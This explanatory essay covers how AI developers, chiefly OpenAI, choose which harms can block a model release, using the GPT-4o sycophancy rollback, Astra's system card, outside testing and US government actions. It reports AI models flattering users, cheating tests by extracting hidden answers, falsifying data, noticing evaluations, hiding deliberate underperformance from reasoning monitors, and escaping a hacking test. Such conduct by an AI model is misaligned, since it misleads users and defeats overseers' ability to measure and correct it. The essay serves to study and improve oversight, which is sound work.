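The people who approve a release mostly look for harms that their company has already listed. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of which kinds of impact to emphasise in the planning stage of risk management, before any testing, when an organisation also decides whom to involve and how much risk to accept. Staff build tests for the listed harms, agree in advance what results would worry them, and prepare safeguards. There may be no test for an unlisted harm, and an employee who is worried about one then has to argue for delaying the launch with little more than an impression.

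In August 2026, hacking was on OpenAI's list of harms that could hold up a release, and the company slowed Astra's development when it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of hacking ability. OpenAI had released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, when flattery was not on any such list, even though some of its testers thought the update felt wrong.

### What is on the lists

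Nearly all developers' safety frameworks cover help with biological and chemical weapons. Most also cover cyberattacks, AI self-improvement (a model speeding up the research that produces its successors) and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The lists differ slightly. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, and Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

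OpenAI's choices about which harms to include are the easiest to follow because it has published its reasons. They appear in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. Ordinary product rules cover many of the other harms.

| Harm | How OpenAI deals with it | What could hold up a release |
|---|---|---|
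| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked category | Reaching the High level without sufficient safeguards |
| Cyberattack | Tracked category | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked category | High requires tighter security; Critical halts development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Loss of control | Research categories, and a category in the 2026 framework | Residual risk above "acceptable levels", though most of the tiers are exploratory |
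| Manipulation of public opinion | Product rules, monitoring, and a category in the 2026 framework | The same in principle, but there are no tiers |
| Hallucination, deception, sycophancy | Review of the model's behaviour | Reviewers' judgement, since May 2025 |
| Self-harm, emotional dependence | Safety tests, training, product rules | No threshold in either framework |
| Bias, privacy, misinformation | Tests, training, product rules | No threshold in either framework |
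| Copyright, job losses | Licences, courts, public policy | No threshold in either framework |

OpenAI also tests for the harms near the bottom. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, simulated before the release, in which an artificial user tried to draw out bad replies. OpenAI measured the share of Astra's messages that complied with its policies, and Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. Astra also made fewer factual errors in a set of conversations where users had caught earlier models getting something wrong.

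Readers can see from a comparison with the last model whether things are improving, but not what result would have held back Astra's release. For hacking, however, OpenAI had written down the Critical level more than a year earlier.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a category only if the risk meets all of these conditions:

1. Plausible: someone can describe a chain of events by which a frontier model leads to severe harm.
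2. Measurable: testers can build evaluations that closely follow the ability in question.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: people could not do the same thing, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

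A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon meets all five conditions, and biological weapons are a tracked category. The harm is plausible because someone with basic training could ask the model for help at each stage, from choosing an agent to releasing it. The risk can be measured, and OpenAI's biology tests follow those same stages and include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. The harm would be severe because an epidemic could kill thousands. The risk is new because no tool in 2021 would have coached a novice through the work. The harm is also irreversible because nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading.

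Mass unemployment could meet the first four conditions and still fail the fifth. It is plausible, and testers can measure whether a model does a job's tasks as well as the people who now do them. The cost could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, if lost wages count as economic damage, and a general replacement for office workers would be new since 2021. But job losses build up over years, and governments could respond with benefits, retraining and taxes. Whether they would do so is a political question, but even a very large harm can fail the fifth condition if a remedy is feasible.

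People who worry mainly about catastrophe have criticized the second condition. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the rules apply only to specific, named and measurable risks. A danger that nobody has thought of or can yet test for cannot trigger them.

OpenAI's partial answer is a second list of "research categories", which it studies but does not track. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to undermine its own safeguards. The list also includes nuclear weapons, whose risks OpenAI thinks could be very severe but says nobody can study fully without access to classified information. Some of these categories still affect a release. For instance, if a model is already at High in a tracked category, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would work despite any ability the model has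 to undermine them.

OpenAI can also change the lists. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it classed Astra as Critical, still using the 2025 definition. Under the 2025 rules, development should halt at that point until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards.

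### How persuasion came off the list, and how it returned

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. The company said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025). In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, it rated the model's persuasive ability borderline "medium" and the other three risks "low", so persuasion was the category in which GPT-4o came closest to the limit.

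The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, leaving only High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and because many of them needed solutions across society, such as standards and laws for showing where content came from. The company kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and said it would keep investigating influence operations.

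The first reason follows from the definition, but that definition counts only casualties and dollars, and a propaganda campaign that swung a national election might kill nobody and do harm with no agreed dollar value. The second reason is stronger for fake videos shared on social media than for a chatbot that is good at changing its own users' minds, since the developer controls the chatbot directly. A little of the old category survived in a research category for models that carry out long attacks on their own, including by tricking people into giving them access. OpenAI's framework could therefore still cover manipulation used to break into a system, but not manipulation used to win an election.

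European rules brought harmful manipulation back into consideration. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to consider this risk, and OpenAI's 2026 framework includes it as one of four risk categories. OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, where its approach "remains exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release often suits manipulation risks better than testing before release.

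Relying on monitoring is reasonable for organised influence campaigns, which show up as patterns across many accounts and which no laboratory test would reveal. But it gives testers no threshold for a model to exceed, so it is hard to see how manipulation would hold up a release in practice. Monitoring is also little use for open-weight models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

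The fault came from training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals to score the model's replies. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

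The update then went through the usual checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it.

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. It had some tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

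Finally, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. People at the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, but no launch test measured it. Researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

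OpenAI released the update despite a few experts' unease, because its test results were good and the users who had tried it liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". Users' approval was a particularly poor guide here because people may rate a model highly for flattering them, so the A/B test was likely to repeat the bias in the training signal instead of catching it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in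 GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough measure or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It started adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to describe known limitations even for small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

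This account comes from OpenAI itself, but it is specific and unflattering enough to be fairly believable. The old persuasion category probably would not have caught the problem, because it covered a model's ability to change people's beliefs, and this model mostly reinforced beliefs they already had. The new commitment might have caught it, since it makes testers' doubts a formal part of the decision. But it doesn't define when a personality fault is serious enough to delay a release, so someone still has to choose to act on those doubts.

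### Should catastrophes come first?

The GPT-4o case also helps explain why companies concentrate on catastrophes. OpenAI reversed the update within days, but nobody could reverse an epidemic that way. Trial and error works tolerably well when a company can notice a harm and undo it. To prevent a catastrophe, the developer has to act before there is an example to learn from, and OpenAI accepts that this may mean building significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

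A short list also has practical advantages. OpenAI says it set its bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. If forty harms could each block a launch, staff would have less time for the few tests that take months, and managers would get used to overruling warnings.

The first argument on the other side is that common harms are already happening and people can count them, while estimates of an AI-assisted epidemic rest on expert judgement and on laboratory studies, which can give ambiguous results, as Anthropic found.

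Common harms can also be very large in total. Suppose the GPT-4o update had pushed one in every 100,000 weekly users into a seriously damaging decision. The rate is invented, but with 500 million users it would mean 5,000 people. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also starts at thousands of people, although it counts only death and grave injury. Rolling back the update would not undo the harm to people who had already acted on the chatbot's encouragement, for example by quitting a job.

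Severity is a good reason to spend most of the safety budget on catastrophes and to act against them on weaker evidence, but it does not explain why no level of other harms should hold up a release. A sycophancy test needs few resources compared with a long biology trial or the monitoring that OpenAI built for Astra, and it would have been worth having in April 2025.

### How much risk is too much?

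Once a harm is on the list, the company has to decide how much of it to accept. Developers mostly use capability thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat, beyond what unlimited use of 2021's tools would provide. Testers can check for something like this, but they can't tell from the result how likely an attack is. The company would also have to estimate how many people would try, how many would get past the safeguards, how much the model would improve their chances, and how many people a successful attack would kill.

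A risk threshold would cap the probability of a given harm, for example at a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. OpenAI partly adopts this approach in its 2026 framework. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, and says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. These harms include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, figures that follow Californian law and are far below those in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI sets no maximum probability for such an incident, and it defines its tiers by models' abilities.

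Companies have a decent excuse for not setting a numerical limit. Two careful analysts' estimates of how many people would attempt a biological attack could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and a company facing a precise-looking limit would be tempted to adjust its guesses until its model passed. Without a number, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the risk a company accepts now is the same size as the one it called acceptable last year.

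Uncertainty is also why developers use safety margins, which are gaps between the test result that triggers action and the result they consider dangerous. To take invented numbers, suppose a score of 80 on some test would mark a dangerous model, and users with better tools tend to get 15 points more out of a model than testers did. The developer should then act at 65. OpenAI treats its own test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release.

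OpenAI also applies a safety margin to unclear results. Some of its tests can rule out a dangerous level of ability but cannot confirm one. For example, a model that fails basic hacking problems can't break into a hardened system, but a model that solves them all may not be able to either. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show that they hadn't. It did this with Astra in August 2026, and further testing confirmed the suspicion when Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. If the suspicion had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks.

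British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer has to keep adding protections until the next one would take money, time and trouble grossly out of proportion to the extra safety. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to install a cheap filter that stopped more misuse, even if the remaining risk was already within a tolerable limit.

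OpenAI's rule, which calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, seems to let the company stop earlier than the British principle would. In one set of tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under a risk threshold, the company would ask how much damage the remaining 8.5% of requests could cause after its filters and monitoring had acted. Under the British principle, it would also ask how much it would cost to raise the refusal rate to 95%.

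Users would bear part of that burden. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work by people defending computer systems, and planned to reduce the interruptions later. The weakness of the British principle is that the developer knows the burden best and has a reason to exaggerate it.

### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available, depends on the baseline used for comparison. For its High level in biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as new models come out. The clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a competitor's risky release uses currently available models instead, so the baseline changes over time.

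As an invented example of a moving baseline, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1.0%, and each developer may release a model if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk at the time of release. A stricter rule would let all releases together add no more than 1 percentage point to the original 1.0%.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Within the moving limit? | Within the fixed limit? |
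|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 1.2% | 1.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth | 1.8% | 2.0% | Yes | Yes, just |
| Sixth | 2.0% | 2.2% | Yes | No |
| Tenth | 2.8% | 3.0% | Yes | No |

After ten releases the risk has tripled, and every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

The example assumes that each model adds something new, and successive frontier models usually do. Each tends to be a little more capable, cheaper or easier to obtain, and those differences accumulate. Marginal analysis is right when two models offer an attacker exactly the same help, because the second then adds almost nothing and withholding it would mostly deprive honest users.

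OpenAI attaches two conditions that should limit the damage. It may relax its safeguards only if this does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, and it must keep them more protective than the other developer's. The first condition has the same gap as the example, since ten increases can each be too small to be meaningful but add up to one that is. The second stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but OpenAI still only has to be more careful than the company that is. Limiting the total increase in risk would require someone to track it across all developers, and no single company is in a position to do that.

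### Why unlike harms are hard to add up

The risks in the marginal-risk example were easy to add up because every release raised the chance of the same event. A real release affects many things at once, and OpenAI's thresholds do not combine these effects. A model that falls just short of High in biology, hacking and self-improvement passes in all three areas, and no rule requires OpenAI to consider whether that is worse than falling just short in one.

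Adding different harms together requires a common unit. OpenAI's definitions set thresholds in deaths or dollars, but these make no sense as an exchange rate. The 2026 framework's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion would imply $20 million per death. The Preparedness Framework's would imply $100 million per death, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. OpenAI presumably never meant either figure as the price of a life. The thresholds define how large a harm must be to count, but don't provide a way to weigh one harm against another.

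Many harms, such as a leaked medical record or a voter believing a lie, have no natural figure in either unit. A company could ask people what they would pay to avoid these harms, but the answers would depend on their income, their values, and whether they expected to be harmed themselves.

Comparing harms is harder still when their probabilities differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills 10 million people, and another is almost certain to lead to 100 deaths scattered among its users. The expected number of deaths is about 100 in both cases. Two people could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about which harm to address first. One might choose the epidemic because a society may never recover from it. The other might choose the scattered deaths because the evidence for them is solid, while the epidemic estimate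 could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

A single score for all of a model's possible harms would therefore mostly reflect the weights its author picked. It seems better to assess each harm separately and set a point at which it would stop the release, even a rough one based on testers' judgement, as OpenAI began to do for its models' behaviour after the GPT-4o update. Whoever approves the release would still have to weigh one harm against another, but if the company published these stopping points, outsiders could at least see which harms it had decided to accept.

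## How good is the evidence behind a release decision?

OpenAI's leaders approved GPT-6 Astra for public release based on an internal Safeguards Report and a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The public got a summary in the system card, which left out details that might help an attacker. The card is long enough to give outsiders a fair idea of what the leaders knew.

Much of the evidence comes from capability tests. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about virology experiments, each with a list of statements. To get credit for a question, Astra had to pick every true statement and no false ones. It answered 56% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22%.

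The card also covers attempts to break the safeguards. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated attacks did get Astra to help write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The company then added protections. One part of the automated search used about as much computing as a single high-end chip could do in 23 years.

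The most direct evidence of danger comes from uplift studies, in which researchers give one group the model and another ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a task. OpenAI mentions earlier laboratory studies of this kind in Astra's card but gives no results. It says further studies could change its decision to treat Astra as High in biology.

The rest came from outside reviewers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks; and Irregular, a security company.

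A system card is useful evidence, but it comes late. OpenAI published Astra's on 3 September, the day it announced the release, so nobody outside the company could challenge the findings beforehand. Six days later OpenAI rewrote parts of the section on alignment, adding limitations and removing a graph that had confused readers. On 22 September it corrected some medical test scores because it had set up the test wrongly. Publishing corrections is good practice, but OpenAI's leaders had already based their decision on the earlier version.

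### How long outside testers get

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published testing times with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. The table gives some of these times, plus the figure for Astra from its system card.

| Model | Outside tester | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
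| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Access began 7 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |

For many models, nobody published how long outside testing lasted, and those tests may have been longer or shorter. But the published times are well below what two sets of guidelines recommend. The EU's code of practice calls at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most testing methods and severe risks. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. GPT-5 came closest, since METR got access four weeks before release.

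Lack of time has limited what evaluators could test and conclude. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. It did report on Astra, but warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time. AISI ran out of time to test how well Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks.

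Testers also need enough access to the model, because with less access they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the replies, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, testers can examine all the model's internal workings and retrain it to see whether a hidden ability appears.

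Companies have reasons to refuse. A tester could leak trade secrets or a method for defeating the safeguards, and company staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods that auditors use in other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and one employee who coordinates the review.

It is hard to test a model without delaying its release. A company can save time by giving testers an early version, but the version it releases may be different. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not check the final configuration before the release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government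 evals* (2026).

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Little public information exists about how evaluators are paid. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a web summary of its work. British taxpayers fund AISI. The four firms that tried to jailbreak Astra have worked with OpenAI on several launches, presumably for a fee, so they know the safeguards well. But a firm that wants another contract also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

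The company largely sets the limits of a test by choosing what to give testers, who then usually choose their own methods. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's full reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. Apollo could not see Sol's reasoning, so it later had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 to check whether Astra was more aware of being tested than earlier models.

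METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

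METR also had to rely on OpenAI for some of the evidence. It concluded that Sol was not at the Critical level for AI self-improvement, but its own main test had produced no usable result. It based the conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress.

Even so, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, though with a grade of C+. OpenAI ranked first partly because it uses a range of outside testers, but as Transformer points out, a company has no obligation to act on what its testers find.

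### How a test can mislead

METR's main test of Sol shows how much a result can depend on how the tester chooses to count cheating. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours, beyond what the test can measure reliably, when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure a sound measurement.

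A test can also underestimate what a model can do. On 60 questions about the practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is between the two, and a company that looked only at the first score might have thought the model safer than it was.

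Test results also depend on time and computing power. Irregular saw Astra break into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but never into a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents, and after 29 hours it broke into a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the targets and the time allowed may have differed.

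Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which is built on known flaws in a browser component, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from 2024 that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

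#### Models that notice the test

Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. This apparent improvement may not carry over to real use, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently with a real user. In 41% of samples across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, and this rose to 51% when it was set to reason for longer.

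The effect could also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI does not yet know whether it would have taken the same actions against real targets.

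OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and having each model write the next step. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still did better by a similar margin.

This is fairly good evidence, but it only removes suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes. Researchers test this control by giving a model an odd rule for its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of about the same length, Astra followed such rules 61% of the time and Sol 16%. When the models were told to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that read their reasoning usually missed Astra but caught Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could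 not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

OpenAI was confident enough to release Astra despite the weaker monitoring because its tests showed the model misbehaving less. In June, METR had described almost this combination as a possible reason for more concern, warning that a later model with far fewer visible faults than Sol might have learned to evade detection. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI could evidently detect it. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at hiding misbehaviour. The tests cannot fully separate these explanations, and OpenAI itself says it needs methods that do not depend on reading a model's reasoning.

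#### From ability to harm

Even an accurate measure of ability is only a rough guide to risk. OpenAI used safer stand-in tasks to test whether Astra could help experts design a new biological weapon, such as predicting how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. Astra scored 0.40, below the warning level of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The company admits that choosing such a number is difficult, and nobody has evidence that 0.60 separates safe models from dangerous ones.

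A high score can also overstate the danger. In SecureBio's test of evading biosecurity screening, Astra produced the first answer to receive full marks. SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, and were unsure whether it would work in practice.

### What a safety case adds

Test results alone do not establish a conclusion, so in a safety case the developer has to state the conclusion, break it down into smaller claims and give evidence for each.

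Suppose a developer claims that criminals cannot use its model for a major cyberattack. The model has two safeguards, refusal training and a separate filter, and each stops 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, only 1% of attempts get past both, but if the same attempts defeat both, 10% do. Testing each safeguard separately can't show which figure is right. In a safety case, the developer would have to state that the safeguards fail independently and support this with evidence. OpenAI already tries to make its biology safeguards fail independently by training Astra's refusals separately from the filters.

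The main objection is that a safety case can give false comfort, because it can only cover hazards that people have thought of. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the key dangers and that the people involved had assumed the plane was safe anyway.

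The problem is probably worse for AI. Engineers had decades of experience with the Nimrod, whereas each new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier one had. OpenAI cites this as a reason it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In July 2026, its models escaped from a hacking test through a software-storage service. A safety case written beforehand would presumably have claimed that the models could not reach the internet, and its writers might easily have overlooked that service.

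Defenders can reply that an ordinary set of tests has the same blind spot and makes it harder to see. If the claim that the models are isolated is written down, a reviewer can challenge it before the test starts. If the claim is false, staff know which part of the argument has failed and what else depended on it. OpenAI's early guidelines for safety cases include investigating incidents to learn from such failures.

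The reply is a convincing reason to write the argument down, but people may still be tempted to treat a long document as permission to go ahead. A reviewer whose job is to find missing hazards, and who can send the case back, offers much more protection against this than one who checks that every section is complete.

### What monitoring after release can find

Some failures are too rare to find before release. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks, the monitor never flagged Astra for the monitor's most serious category, harmful behaviour that forms part of a wider plan. Under a common statistical rule, something that happens zero times in *n* trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, which here is one in 18,000. At that rate, there could be more than 5,000 cases if users gave the model 100 million similar tasks. This estimate assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that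 users' tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff, and both assumptions are optimistic.

Monitoring can also catch an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking requests and spreads them over several accounts. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts of this kind and can restrict or ban the accounts involved. New jailbreaks also appear after release, because far more people are then looking for them.

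For Astra, OpenAI added a system that reads the model's reasoning and actions while the model uses tools for customers, and can pause a conversation if something looks seriously wrong. The system runs alongside the model, so the model may do damage before the system reacts. For some requests from other companies' software, the system cannot connect the separate steps or stop the conversation automatically.

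These are arguments for releasing a model gradually and learning from each stage, provided the stages are long enough to learn anything. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. A few days may be enough to catch a common fault or an obvious jailbreak, but Solaiman estimated that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks.

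"Release and learn" also means that users, and people who have never used the model, may discover a harm by suffering it. They did not agree to be testers, and most will not know that the company is still looking for faults. Exposing them to a harm is easier to defend when it was too rare, or depended too much on real use, for any reasonable test to find. OpenAI could have tested the GPT-4o update for sycophancy before the launch, so exposing people to that harm was much harder to defend.

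## What power has the US government used over releases?

Until June 2026 the US government influenced releases mainly by testing models that companies had agreed to hand over. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of this testing. CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies also give it versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests.

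The tests cover hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do if a model did badly, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

This was already a change of direction, because President Donald Trump had scrapped Joe Biden's rule that AI companies must share their safety tests with officials on his first day back in office (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Officials became more worried in April, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability.

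### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order is about defending government computer systems. In section 3, Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their strongest models early. The work is led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted.

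| Question | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count as "covered"? | Those above a threshold of hacking ability, set through a classified process | The threshold |
| Who decides? | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | Whether a developer can dispute the decision |
| How long does the government get? | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners" | Any minimum |
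| Who are the trusted partners? | The developer and the government choose them together | How they choose |
| What follows from the tests? | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" | Whether a bad result has any consequence |

The 30-day period ends when a developer plans to start a limited release, for example to companies that run power grids or banks, and the public may get the model later. Thirty days is the maximum, so a three-day review would satisfy the order. An earlier draft asked for at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026).

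The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as building the benchmark. The agencies involved may also want to use the models themselves. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

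Trump also disclaimed any intention to set up licensing. Nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This wording only prevents officials from treating that section as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

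### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse, and a small number of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

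Bloomberg obtained a copy of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the News Times version of Bloomberg's story, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

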